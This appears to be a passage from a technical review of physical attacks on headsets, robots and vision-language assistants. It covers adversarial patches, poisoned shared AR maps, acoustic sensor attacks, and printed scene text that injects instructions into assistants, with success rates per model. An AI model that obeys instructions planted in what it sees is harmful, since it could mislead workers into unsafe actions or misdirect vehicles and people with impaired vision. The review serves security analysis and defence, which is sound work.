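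*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 attack in which a highly textured patch caused false loop closures in ORB-SLAM. The attacker could add the patch digitally or put it up in the scene. The proposed defence was to give robots a collection of attacked images so that they could reject similar ones. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype attack on the location estimate in *SoK*, a broader review of sensor attacks, using ORB-SLAM2 and the KITTI recordings.

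In their main experiments, Malone and colleagues altered the feature vectors computed from images, not the images themselves. They used recordings from an office and a campus, and changed 10% to 50% of the numbers in the vectors. Some attacks inserted random or constant values, while others copied values from an earlier image or from the vector of a stored place.

Random values did little damage, but values from a stored place caused large errors. To see why, suppose the squared distance between the vectors of two unrelated places is 2, and the attacker replaces a share *s* of the numbers for place A with those for place B. The altered vector is at a squared distance of about 2*s* from A and 2(1 − *s*) from B, so B becomes the closer match once *s* exceeds one half. Random values add roughly the same distance to every stored place, so A usually stays closest. When Malone and colleagues mixed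 all their attacks, the errors rose sharply between 40% and 50%.

An attacker who can do this already has access inside the system, so a printed poster might have a very different effect. In a separate test that did change images, the researchers computed FGSM perturbations on the MixVPR network and applied them to 3,876 images from a car. The table shows how often each network's first choice was within 3 m of the true place.

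| Network | Original images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |

The attack transferred only partly to the three networks it wasn't made for. To see how much damage was possible, Malone and colleagues also computed the perturbations using the true locations, which a real attacker might not know.

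### Simulated attack detectors

Malone and colleagues also asked how accurate an attack detector would need to be. They used a program that raised alarms at chosen rates instead of a real detector, and a simulated robot responded to the alarms by switching between two speeds. Each image had a 10% chance of being attacked at one speed and a 70% chance at the other, and the safer speed changed along the route.

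A detector that caught 75% of attacks and gave false alarms on 25% of normal images cut the average position error by about half. In the office, for example, NetVLAD's average error fell from 1.35 to 0.69 m. But its largest error stayed at 35.5 m, so the robot could still get its position badly wrong.

These results depend on frequent attacks. At a constant speed, attacks affected about 40% of the robot's images. If an attacker altered only 1% of a headset's images, the same detector would catch 75 attacks in 10,000 images but also raise 2,475 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The experiment also assumes that changing speed makes attacks less likely, and a headset-wearing worker who sees an alarm has no obvious way to do the same.

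### False entries in a map that several people share

Two workers' headsets need a shared map to show the same arrow over the same valve. One headset uploads camera images to a server, which extracts keypoints and their 3D positions and stores the arrow's position relative to them. When the second headset uploads its view, the server finds the matching keypoints and returns the arrow. For large outdoor maps, the headset may also send its GPS position.

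An attacker can exploit this without breaking into the server. In *That Doesn't Go There*, Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used ordinary app functions and false evidence of their phone's location to attack Google's Cloud Anchor and Geospatial API, and Meta's street-mapping service, Mapillary.

Cloud Anchor stores small local maps that any participant can add to. The researchers displayed a photograph of a place on a laptop screen and moved a Samsung Galaxy S20 in front of it, as if they were in that place. In a read attack, they retrieved an overlay, such as a private note, that someone had left in the real place. In a write attack, they added an overlay through the photograph, and a victim in the real place later saw it.

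The researchers tried each attack 16 times in each of six places, first with a matching scene and then with added or changed objects.

| Attack on Cloud Anchor | Matching scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 76 of 96 (79%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Write | 56 of 96 (58%) | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Write with a trigger | 78 of 96 (81%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

Writing worked in 15 of 16 attempts at a pool but in only one of 16 in a garden, where legitimate users also had trouble creating an anchor. Success fell by roughly 15% to 25% when the real place was much darker than the photograph.

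In the version with a trigger, the attacker put a marked sheet of paper and a spinner beside the photograph. Later placing the same objects in the real scene made the false overlay more likely to appear. The overlay still appeared about half the time without them, so the trigger doesn't reliably control when it appears.

An attacker also has to join the session. Slocum and colleagues note that apps often contain the access credentials, and that the default room codes are easy to guess because they are whole numbers starting at 1. At our valve wall, someone with an old photograph could then write a "cooling water" label onto the drain valve without entering the plant.

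The Geospatial API uses Google's Street View images, so ordinary users can't change its map, but they can try to read overlays remotely. The researchers placed 23 overlays around a campus, photographed the locations and used an app to fake the phone's GPS position. They retrieved every overlay with a Galaxy S21 held 0.5 m from the screen showing the photos. They succeeded less often at greater distances and at 0.25 m, where the camera couldn't focus properly.

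Mapillary lets users upload street images. In a test area that Mapillary had agreed to, the researchers uploaded 15 image sequences with false GPS positions, and the service accepted them all. In another test, they edited a stop sign into several photographs of a street without one, and Mapillary added the sign to its map. The sign had to look realistic, grow at the right rate as the camera approached, and appear in at least three images.

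Mapillary had no public augmented reality viewer, so Slocum and colleagues built one with its open-source software to show what a victim might see. After they swapped the positions of two image sequences, a "dig safe" sign appeared beside an underground gas pipe. This is a plausible result of poisoned map data, but no commercial headset or phone app displayed the sign.

### Checking that a contributor is really there

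A depth camera registers a photograph on a monitor as flat, unlike a real desk. Slocum and colleagues based a defence on this difference and tested it with a HoloLens 2, the only headset in the study. They collected colour and depth images of 15 real scenes and the same scenes shown on monitors, then trained a network on 12 scenes and tested it on the other three. Its precision was 84% and its recall 80%, so it made frequent mistakes. Three scenes are also too few to show how it would perform in a plant, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who also falsifies the depth data.

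They also propose allowing only trusted users to change a map, or giving more weight to users with a good record. A site could display QR codes that change regularly, so an old photograph would no longer be enough. For the valve wall, restricting who can change the map is simplest, because the plant knows who its workers are. This restriction wouldn't stop a read attack, and it would cost a crowd-sourced street map many of its contributors.

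### How far a tracking error moves an overlay

If the headset's estimate of its heading is off by an angle θ, a label at distance *Z* moves sideways by about

*Z* tan θ

At 3 m, an error of 5 degrees moves the label by 3 × tan 5°, or about 26 cm. If valves are 20 cm apart, an arrow meant for one valve lands 6 cm beyond the next. An error of 1.9 degrees moves the arrow 10 cm, halfway to the neighbouring valve. At 1 m, a 10 cm shift takes an error of 5.7 degrees.

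If the headset's position estimate is instead 10 cm too far to one side, every label moves by 10 cm, whatever its distance. The heading and position errors can also partly cancel out. If the heading error moves labels to the right and the position error moves them 10 cm to the left, a label 1 m away is only about 1 cm off, while one 3 m away is 16 cm off. A worker who finds a nearby label in the right place therefore can't assume that the distant ones are right too.

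These errors matter most when a colleague's headset stored the arrow in a shared map, because then even a constant error in the worker's own headset makes the arrow appear in the wrong place.

An attacker who wants the worker to close the drain valve needs an error of about 20 cm in the right direction. The 7 m error in Chen and colleagues' corridor would put the arrow beyond the wall, and the worker would probably stop trusting the display. Ebine and colleagues point out that such a static patch can't steer the error in a chosen direction. They steered it with a moving pattern, but didn't try to hold it at a chosen size. A false entry in a shared map avoids the problem because the attacker chooses where to put the label, and the attack works even if the victim's tracking is perfect.

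## Whether motion sensors protect tracking from false images

A pattern on a wall can't affect a headset's motion sensors. If a wearer stands still in front of a video that drifts downwards, the camera images suggest that she is rising, but the motion sensors register no upward movement. Ebine and colleagues suggested adding motion sensors as a defence against their moving pattern, but this defence is untested.

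### Combining camera and motion data

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers, which measure changes in velocity, and gyroscopes, which measure how fast the headset turns. The IMU keeps working when the camera's images are poor. *HS-SLAM* (2025) notes that camera-only tracking works poorly during rapid movement or when the lens is covered.

Position estimates from the IMU alone drift over time. The software calculates position by adding up the acceleration readings twice, so a constant error *a* becomes a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.02 m/s² puts the headset 1 cm off after one second, 25 cm off after five and 1 m off after ten. The software can correct this drift with camera images because they show fixed objects in the room.

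Combining the two is called visual-inertial fusion, and its simplest form is a weighted average. If the camera gives a movement *c* with a typical error *p*, and the motion sensors give *m* with a typical error *q*, the combined estimate is

*x* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*m*, with *w* = *q*² / (*p*² + *q*²)

Suppose the worker takes a small step sideways. The camera estimate is 10 cm with a typical error of 1 cm, and the IMU estimate is 14 cm with a typical error of 2 cm. The camera gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 10.8 cm.

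Now suppose she stands still while a moving pattern produces a camera estimate of 30 cm of movement. The IMU estimate is 0, but with the same weights the combined estimate is 24 cm, more than the distance between two valves. If the software detects that the images are unreliable and cuts their weight to 0.1, the error shrinks to 3 cm. Most of the protection therefore comes from changing the weights when the images are unreliable.

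Real trackers are more elaborate. According to *Global SLAM Using 5G ToA Integration* (2024), some use a filter that updates the estimate step by step, while others, including ORB-SLAM3, search for the path that best fits a whole window of camera and motion data.

### Three assumptions behind the protection

The argument for fusion assumes that the camera and the IMU fail independently, and that the software can detect which one is wrong and then rely on the other.

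It is fair to assume that accidental failures of the camera and the motion sensors are independent. If each fails in 1% of minutes, both fail together in about one minute in 10,000. The assumption also holds for an attacker who has only a poster. But an attacker with a second tool can disturb both at once, and the estimate for accidents then no longer applies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, describes sound that disturbs gyroscopes and electromagnetic interference that corrupts the link between an IMU and a flight controller.

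It is harder to tell which sensor is wrong than to detect that the camera and IMU disagree. If the camera estimates 30 cm of movement and the IMU estimates none, either could be wrong. Ebine and colleagues want to use the IMU to detect false images. *Banshee* (2026), a study of sound attacks on drone cameras, proposes the reverse, using movement estimated from images to detect false motion data. Each check works if the designer has correctly guessed which sensor the attacker will target. A third source, such as lidar or another camera whose view doesn't include the pattern, could show which estimate is wrong. The HoloLens 2 has four tracking cameras, so a poster in front of the wearer may leave some of their images unaffected.

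An attacker might also avoid a clear disagreement between the images and the motion sensors by moving a projected pattern very gradually. If the pattern starts moving as if the worker were accelerating at 0.02 m/s², she appears to have moved 25 cm after five seconds. The accelerometer can't rule this out if its own error can reach 0.02 m/s². A false head turn is harder to hide because the gyroscope measures turning directly. None of the experiments below used a pattern that moved this gradually.

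Even when the software correctly rejects the images, it can rely on the IMU only briefly. With the accelerometer error above, the arrow is off by a whole valve in under five seconds, but a poster beside the valve may stay in view for minutes.

### Dropped frames and a simulated jogger

Chandio and colleagues tested attacks that manipulate both camera images and motion-sensor data. In their scenario, a jogger wearing a headset follows a virtual runner along a set route at a set pace. The attacker wants to change the jogger's speed or lead her off the route.

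Researchers recorded about two and a half hours of camera and motion data with a HoloLens 2 on trails, in suburbs, downtown and indoors. Microsoft doesn't publish the headset's tracking algorithm, so the researchers used SelectFusion, a neural network that combines images with inertial data and relies more on one when the other deteriorates. They trained it on three quarters of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

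The attacks used real images instead of computed patterns. Removing frames made the scene change faster, so the jogger seemed to speed up and the app told her to slow down. Repeating old frames had the opposite effect. Two other attacks misaligned the data, one to send her to the right destination by another route and the other to send her to the wrong destination. In each case, the attacker altered the inertial data to match.

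The attack software kept its changes inconspicuous by timing them. It compared successive frames and waited until both the images and the motion data were changing little. It then altered a limited number of frames and stopped if the scene began to change.

Attacking only one kind of data caused small deviations, which is evidence that fusion helps. Attacking both at once caused a larger deviation than the two separate attacks added together. When the attacker could alter up to ten frames at a time, the estimated speed changed by up to 0.3 m/s. In the attack that led to a wrong destination, the estimated position changed by 32 m and the orientation by 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees).

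However, Chandio and colleagues produced the jogger's 32 m error by altering recorded data on a computer, not by carrying out the attack while someone jogged. They assumed from earlier work that a malicious app could intercept the camera frames and that sound could control the motion sensors. To intercept the frames, the app would need access to the ones that the headset's own tracker uses.

The assumption about sound is more doubtful. Some of the attacks require the inertial signal to double, halve or reverse, but in the paper's equation, sound adds a vibration to the real signal. To double the signal from a jogger's changing movements, the attacker would have to produce a matching signal at every moment. Doubling the raw accelerometer reading would also double the measured pull of gravity, which is always part of the reading, so a check of the average could expose the attack. The description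 is also inconsistent, since the attacker doubles the inertial signal to simulate a faster jogger in one passage and reduces it in another.

The attack lost half its effect when 20% of the frame alterations failed, raising the speed from 2 to 2.1 m/s instead of the intended 2.2 m/s. Chandio and colleagues call 20% an overestimate of the likely failure rate, but they had no measurements from a headset under acoustic attack to support this.

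They also describe the attacks as undetectable by system checks. However, they tested only whether the similarity between successive frames stayed within its usual range, and they don't know which checks a HoloLens 2 performs.

### Sound against a HoloLens 2

In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) carried out the acoustic part on a real headset. Their attack interferes with a sensor and leaves the images unchanged, so it isn't an adversarial image perturbation. It is relevant because it shows whether an attacker can disturb the sensors that are supposed to expose a false image, and whether good images then keep the tracking accurate.

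An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate, so the sensor registers headset movement that didn't occur. The HoloLens 2's accelerometer and gyroscope both responded to sound from a portable speaker a few centimetres away.

Before attacking the headset's tracker, Huang and colleagues added false accelerations to recordings and ran them through open-source software. In one recording, a person walked about 4 m in 10 seconds. A constant error of 2.1 m/s² shifted ORB-SLAM3's final position by about 1.1 m, roughly five times the distance between two valves. Without a camera, the same error would have produced a shift of roughly 105 m, so the images reduced the shift by about 99%.

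When the false acceleration was large enough, ORB-SLAM3 lost track of its position. It then started a new map and set its position to zero, an effect that Huang and colleagues call snapback. The images were good throughout, but the software didn't rely on them instead.

OpenVINS, another tracker, doesn't reset in this way. Its estimated position drifted towards infinity, and virtual objects flew out of view. A short disturbance early in a recording could also cause this long after the disturbance ended, because the error kept building up.

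### What happened to the overlays

Huang and colleagues then put the HoloLens 2 on a remote-controlled toy car and played a tone as the car drove forward. When the car and the sound stopped, the headset's estimated position jumped back to zero. This worked in more than 90% of attempts.

Suppose the worker starts 5 m from the valve wall and walks 3 m towards it. The app has stored the arrow 5 m ahead of her starting point. After a snapback, the headset treats her current position as the start and draws the arrow 5 m ahead of her, although the valve is only 2 m away. She would probably notice this. Huang and colleagues also saw virtual objects drift by a few tens of centimetres while the sound played. This smaller error is more dangerous at the valve wall because the arrow could end up on a neighbouring valve.

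They built four applications to show the consequences:

- In a racing game controlled by moving the headset, the virtual car kept returning to its starting point.
- A virtual keyboard drifted up and down, which could make a user press the wrong keys.
- A virtual wall that the user should have been able to walk past stayed in front of the headset and blocked the view of a notice board.
- A virtual bomb, which the app should have kept outside another user's private office, moved inside with the headset. Here the person wearing the headset is the attacker.

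These tests measured where the virtual objects went. They didn't measure how many wrong keys people pressed or whether anyone noticed the attack.

Volume and movement both affected the results. The snapback attack failed below about half the speaker's maximum volume, perhaps because the cameras could compensate for the smaller error. This threshold is approximate because each volume had only five trials. The effect still occurred when the speaker also played loud rock music, which largely hid the tone.

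Sound also failed to cause a snapback when the headset was stationary. Huang and colleagues suspect that the headset can filter out the vibration as noise when there is no real movement. However, the keyboard drifted and jumped back in the keyboard attack, which they list as an attack on a stationary user. They don't discuss this difference, which may arise because a person standing still always moves a little.

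The attacker's control was limited. False forward and backward accelerations sometimes produced vertical errors, so an attacker would need careful preparation to send the arrow to a particular valve. Huang and colleagues also say that the precise control assumed in earlier work is difficult in practice, because the sensor is inside the headset and conditions change. This makes the matched manipulations in Chandio and colleagues' attack less plausible.

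### Conflicting results on the Quest 3

When Huang and colleagues played a range of tones to a Quest 3, its motion sensors showed no obvious response. They suggest that the headset's casing or the position of its sensors may protect it. But *False Reality*, which also describes the controller attack discussed earlier, reports that ultrasound disturbed the Quest 3's estimated position in 15 of 20 trials. Across four headsets, including two Quest 2s with different software, the attack succeeded in 68 of 80 trials.

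The two studies used different speakers and signals. Huang and colleagues also looked for a response in the raw sensor readings, while the other team looked for a change in position. The Quest 3 therefore can't be considered immune, and nobody has explained why the results differ.

*False Reality* also tested people. In 15 walks, participants went an average of 0.6 m past the edge of the safe area because the virtual room had shifted. They were in full virtual reality and couldn't see the real room. A worker with a passthrough or see-through headset would see a wall in front of her, but she could still follow a misplaced virtual arrow.

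The study's simulations help explain which disturbances fusion can withstand. The researchers added a false turning speed, alternating evenly between left and right, to the motion data in drone recordings. If this speed peaks at *A* radians a second and completes *f* cycles a second, the false angle varies over a range of *A*/(π*f*) radians. At a peak of 1 radian a second, the range is 3.6 degrees at five cycles a second, but only 0.9 degrees at 20.

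| Tracker | Error without interference | 5 swings a second | 20 swings a second | 40 swings a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM | 0.149 m | 0.300 m | 0.154 m | 0.171 m |
| VINS-Mono | 0.168 m | 0.831 m | 0.279 m | 0.286 m |
| Kimera-VIO | 0.161 m | 0.418 m | 0.387 m | 0.186 m |

The slowest swings did the most harm to all three trackers, while the faster ones barely affected ORB-SLAM. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper calls them mean absolute errors but most are larger than the root-mean-square errors given beside them, which is impossible for the same set of measurements.

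### Countermeasures, mostly untested

The simplest protection against sound is to keep it away from the sensor. *Banshee* suggests acoustic foam or metal fabric, but warns that these add weight and cost and that loud sound may still get through. Better filters and amplifiers would also help, though they require new hardware.

Huang and colleagues suggest reading the sensor at irregular intervals, so that a steady tone no longer produces a steady error. Developers would have to adapt the tracking software to the altered readings. They also suggest tying virtual objects to anchors stored in the cloud. An anchor at the valve wall could put the arrow back after a snapback, but the headset would have to recognise the wall from its images, and a poster might prevent that. Huang and colleagues tested none of these ideas. Chandio and colleagues list intrusion detection, sound damping and filtering,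 also without testing them, and doubt that any single measure would stop a combined attack.

*Banshee* reports that attacks on drones were less successful when an alarm triggered a limit on how fast the camera mount could turn. Headsets have no equivalent defense, because software can't slow down the wearer's head.

*False Reality* tested a small vibrating motor, the only countermeasure that volunteers tried on a headset. The motor vibrates when the IMU registers vertical movement, so a wearer who feels strong vibration while standing still knows that something is wrong. Five volunteers used a PICO 4 Pro with and without the motor. Their average score for noticing the attack was 1.8 without it and 3.2 with it, on a scale from 1 to 4 where 2 means noticing within five minutes and 3 within one minute. The motor warns the wearer but doesn't correct her tracked position. It also wouldn't help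 against a false image, because the IMU would be working normally.

### How far fusion can be trusted

There is good evidence that fusing camera and motion-sensor data reduces the effect of weak, brief or rapidly alternating errors in one kind of sensor. The same evidence shows that trackers can fail when the error is large or lasts too long, even though the other sensor still works. Chandio and colleagues' results suggest that matched changes to both sensors' data would do more damage, but nobody has physically produced such changes on a headset.

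There is less evidence that fusion protects tracking from false images than the argument for fusion suggests. Siren Song disturbed the motion sensors while the images stayed accurate, whereas a poster falsifies the images and leaves the motion sensors accurate. The gyroscope should make a sudden false turn easy to catch, but a slow sideways shift could be much harder to detect. A useful first test would be to insert a patch like that of Chen and colleagues into the HoloLens 2 recordings that Chandio and colleagues published, and run the same tracker with and without the motion data.

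## Written text that misleads vision-language assistants

Written text in a headset's view can lead its assistant to give a dangerous answer, even when the headset tracks its position perfectly. If someone tapes a card with instructions for AI assistants beside a drain valve, the camera photographs it along with the pipes, and the vision-language model (VLM) that answers a worker's questions receives the text. The attacker doesn't need a gradient, a projector or access to the model. Researchers have tested such scene-text injection on photographs from smart glasses and, in a few cases, on the glasses' own assistant.

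### Why reading and obeying are hard to separate

A VLM typically cuts an image into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. It does the same with each word or part of a word in the prompt, so that image and text end up in one common format. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the process as

*y* = *fₗ*(*fᵥ*(*I*), *fₜ*(*p*))

Here *fᵥ* encodes the image *I*, *fₜ* encodes the prompt *p*, and the language model *fₗ* produces the answer *y* from both. The prompt usually contains the developer's instructions as well as the wearer's question.

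In the language model, a step called attention determines how much each vector contributes to the next word. It gives every vector a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the same formula that a classifier uses for its labels. The formula has no term for who wrote the text. If the worker's question scores 2 and the words on the card score 3, their shares are 27% and 73%. A real model repeats this calculation many times in many layers, so no single share determines the answer.

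Developers mark where the user's message begins and train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions written on a card, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore every wording.

A strict rule against following instructions in images would also block useful requests. The worker may ask the assistant to guide her through the shutdown steps printed on the pump. The assistant then has to follow the notice on the pump and ignore the card next to it, although both contain commands. In *SEOYUN*, Kwon (2026) proposes printing notices on exam papers to make AI systems refuse to answer the questions, but acknowledges that even a notice with a good purpose is untrusted content to the model and has no special authority.

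A card can also be more effective if it addresses the assistant by name. In a small test in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), four models were more likely to follow text in an image if it used the name their prompt had given them. The names of commercial assistants are public, so an attacker can easily use them.

### False facts, planted instructions and pixel patterns

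A false "cooling water" tag on the drain valve gives the model a wrong fact, while the card gives it an instruction. NVIDIA's pattern that turned "stop" into "go" contains no words, and a change of view can destroy its effect. Written words keep their meaning in a different font or colour, and sometimes in another language, so an attack that uses them is much easier to transfer from a computer to a real wall.

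The difference also affects the defence, because a model that ignored every instruction in a scene would still be misled by the false tag. Training against pixel patterns wouldn't help with the tag or the card, since the model already reads both correctly.

Real attacks can combine these methods. A sign that falsely says a roof is safe for landing is worded as a factual claim, but a drone may treat it as permission to land. An attacker can also use a search program to choose a sign's words and colours, so an attack made of ordinary writing may still involve a lot of computation.

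### From mislabelled pictures to signs for robots

Researchers call the use of misleading words in images a typographic attack. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) traces the idea to the 2021 study *Multimodal Neurons*. That study examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that a written label could override the object in a picture.

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) made misleading text look like a natural part of the scene. Given a photograph and a question about it, GPT-4o chose a plausible wrong answer and a suitable place to write it, such as a wall or a T-shirt. An image generator then wrote the text there. In a preliminary test, the text worked best when it was a possible answer to the question and fitted the picture.

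The success rates should be compared with the models' error rates without an attack. On 500 general questions, GPT-4o answered wrongly 35.6% of the time without an attack and 52.4% with one, so about two thirds of the apparent successes may have been errors it would have made anyway. When GPT-4o had to choose between two names for an object, the text raised its error rate only from 0.2% to 7.8%. Cao and colleagues also printed the text and photographed it in real scenes, but they present only four such cases, too few to estimate a success rate.

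Burbano and colleagues wanted to change what a machine does, not just how it describes a scene. Their method searches for words and colours that work across many images of the same kind of scene. In the physical test, a second vehicle blocked a small robot vehicle's path, so it should have stopped. The researchers put up a printed sign with an instruction to continue and counted how often the model followed it.

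| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. Better object recognition wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the model had already recognised the vehicle.

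The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. In a simulated drone landing, the full method succeeded against GPT-4o 72.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for good wording in plain colours and 6.3% for poor wording in optimised colours. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system's instructions and can try out signs on the model beforehand, but an attacker at the valve wall would have less information.

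Ling and colleagues also dropped the assumption, made in earlier work, that the attacker knows the user's question. They selected texts in advance that should work with many questions and placed them where a model was likely to attend to them. In tests with a camera on a ground vehicle, they report success rates above 80% despite motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text rotation.

### Twelve models and photographs from Meta glasses

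Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, provide the most direct evidence for smart glasses. They tested six scenarios, each with a different aim for the attacker:

- **Refusal:** the assistant doesn't analyse the scene, such as slides in a meeting.
- **Navigation:** it gives the wrong direction to an exit.
- **Safety:** it describes a path with stairs or another hazard as safe.
- **Toxic content:** it uses an offensive word.
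- **Bias:** it describes a person in a negative way.
- **Framing:** it gives a one-sided, negative account of an event.

Some people who would ask a headset's assistant about directions or hazards have impaired vision. An attacker doesn't need to hide misleading text from a wearer who can't read it, and that wearer may have no easy way to check the assistant's answer.

The attacker in this study knows the type of scene but not the exact question. GPT-5.2 wrote candidate texts of up to 15 words for each scene. The researchers placed each text below a clean image, tried it with several likely questions and kept the most effective texts. They tested 12 models on 600 digital images, 100 for each scenario, and reported success rates of up to 96%.

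GPT-5.2 also judged the answers. In the navigation scenario, a wrong direction counted as a successful attack only if the answer didn't attribute it to the added text. This condition is sensible because an answer that mentions a sign gives the wearer a reason to check it.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed the texts, placed them in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs while wearing Meta smart glasses. They tested the same 12 models on the photographs. The glasses served only as a camera, so the results don't show how Meta's own assistant would have answered.

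The table gives success rates for eight of the models at each distance, with all six scenarios combined.

| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.8% | 21.6% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
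| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 4.8% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.1% | 9.5% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Across all 12 models, the average fell from about 27% at 1 m to 13% at 2.5 m. One likely reason is that distant letters cover too few pixels. On the illustrative headset camera used earlier, a letter 2 cm tall spans about 15 pixels at 1 m and 6 at 2.5 m. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested harmful requests written into images and found that a font size of 6 pixels produced almost no successful attacks on any of four models, while medium sizes worked best.

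Distance protected some models more than others. GPT-4o's rate fell to zero at 2.5 m, while Llama 4 Scout's hardly changed. Poor light and a 45-degree viewing angle had smaller effects. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate was 55.4% in bright light and 48.2% in dim light.

Most of the rates at each distance are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that each comes from 42 photographs. If so, one photograph changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points, and the small rises in the table may be chance. Li and colleagues also report that text near the top of the image generally worked better, but the rates for position seem to come from only 14 photographs each, so they are weak evidence for this pattern.

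### Large differences between tasks, and an unexplained 60%

A single rate for each model does not show the even larger differences between scenarios. The next table uses photographs taken in bright light from within 2 m, with no defence applied.

| Model | Refusal | Navigation | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23.0% | 88.4% | 76.9% |
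| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 53.8% | 0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 0% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.3% | 30.7% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.7% | 0% | 61.5% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are generally more vulnerable when they make decisions than when they describe something. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception, since attacks on it succeeded most often when they aimed to bias its descriptions. It resisted the safety attack that usually worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was more vulnerable than the older model to the navigation attack. A developer who switches to a newer model therefore has to test every task again.

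The rates in this table appear to come from 26 photographs per scenario. Even if none of 26 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 11%, so the zeros don't prove that a model is immune.

The abstract gives a maximum success rate of 60% in real-world settings, but the full results include five rates of 100%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 60% may be an average across the six scenarios for the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, whose rates at 1, 1.5 and 2 m average 59.5%. But its combined rate at 1 m alone was 66.7%, so 60% isn't the maximum for combined scenarios either.

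The main text also doesn't say how often the models gave the attacker's answer when no text was present. Cao and colleagues' results show how much such errors can inflate a success rate. These errors probably matter less here, because the success rates usually fell below 16% once a defence had blurred the text. If such errors had caused most of the successes, blurring would have made little difference.

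### Text that the wearer can't read or doesn't see

Li and colleagues also tried texts in Chinese and German, which a wearer may not understand. Burbano and colleagues used signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, and in one example of each, the sign made a driving model turn left although pedestrians were crossing. Wearers can still notice a sign they cannot read, and someone who works at the valve wall every day might ask why there is a new notice in German.

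Li and colleagues' fluorescent ink is invisible in normal light and appears under an ultraviolet lamp, so the attacker can turn the text on and off, as with a projector. However, the ink turns ultraviolet light into visible light, so a wearer looking at the text could see it while the lamp is on. The attacker still has to rely on the wearer looking elsewhere or not understanding what the text is for.

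The paper does not report separate success rates for foreign-language or fluorescent text, and its main text describes no test of whether wearers noticed either kind. The photographs show that such text is possible, but not how often it would mislead an assistant without alerting the wearer.

Tiny print seems like a simpler way to write a message that only a camera can read. Kwon worked through an example with a page 35 cm from the reader. A person with normal vision can distinguish details about one arcminute apart, or one sixtieth of a degree. At this distance, the smallest visible detail is

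350 mm × tan(1/60°) ≈ 0.10 mm

For the camera, Kwon assumes a horizontal field of view of 100 degrees and an image 4,032 pixels wide. The width on the page that each pixel covers is

2 × 350 mm × tan(50°) / 4,032 ≈ 0.21 mm

The eye therefore resolves detail about twice as fine as the camera's pixels. If the software shrinks the image to 1,536 pixels wide before passing it to the model, each pixel covers 0.54 mm, and the eye resolves detail about five times as fine.

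The smallest detail the eye can resolve and the width covered by one pixel both grow in proportion to distance, so moving further away doesn't help the attacker. At 2 m, the eye resolves about 0.58 mm, while a pixel of the reduced image covers 3.1 mm. The smallest letters that a person with normal vision can read on an eye chart are five arcminutes tall, or 2.9 mm at this distance, which is less than one pixel in the reduced image. If a model needs letters 10 pixels tall, the attacker has to print them about 3 cm high, and the worker could read them easily.

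Under these assumptions, an attacker can't make text that only the camera can read just by printing it small. Kwon warns that the calculation compares sampling and doesn't predict when a model can read text. A zoom lens, or software that analyses an image in separate full-resolution pieces, would change the result. *SEOYUN* reports no tests on models, so it also offers no evidence that its exam notices work.

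People can also fail to notice text they could easily read. A wide-angle camera captures a card at the edge of the scene while the worker looks at the valve in the middle. An attacker may therefore gain more by putting the text in a dull notice among many others than by printing it very small.

### What happened on the glasses themselves

Zhang and colleagues' survey *Evil Vizier* described how headsets send queries to language models. The group also tested the assistant on Ray-Ban Meta glasses with two kinds of written attack and two natural hazards.

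In the first case, the wearer asked how many calories a packet of biscuits contained. The assistant answered about 170 in one picture, but in the picture the researchers marked as unsafe, it answered about 200 and gave a different brand name. The researchers attribute the false information to a sticker on the product.

In the second case, the wearer asked the assistant to describe a computer screen. Text on the screen made the assistant decline and say hello instead. Different text made it announce a discount at a cosmetics shop.

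The hazard cases involved no misleading text. The wearer asked how to clean a sink of dishes that also contained a mobile phone, and the assistant gave washing instructions without mentioning the phone. When asked how long to heat a bowl with a metal spoon in it, the assistant suggested one to two minutes without warning about the spoon, and described soup although the bowl was empty. An assistant can therefore give unsafe advice without an attack, so a dangerous answer alone isn't evidence that someone planted an instruction.

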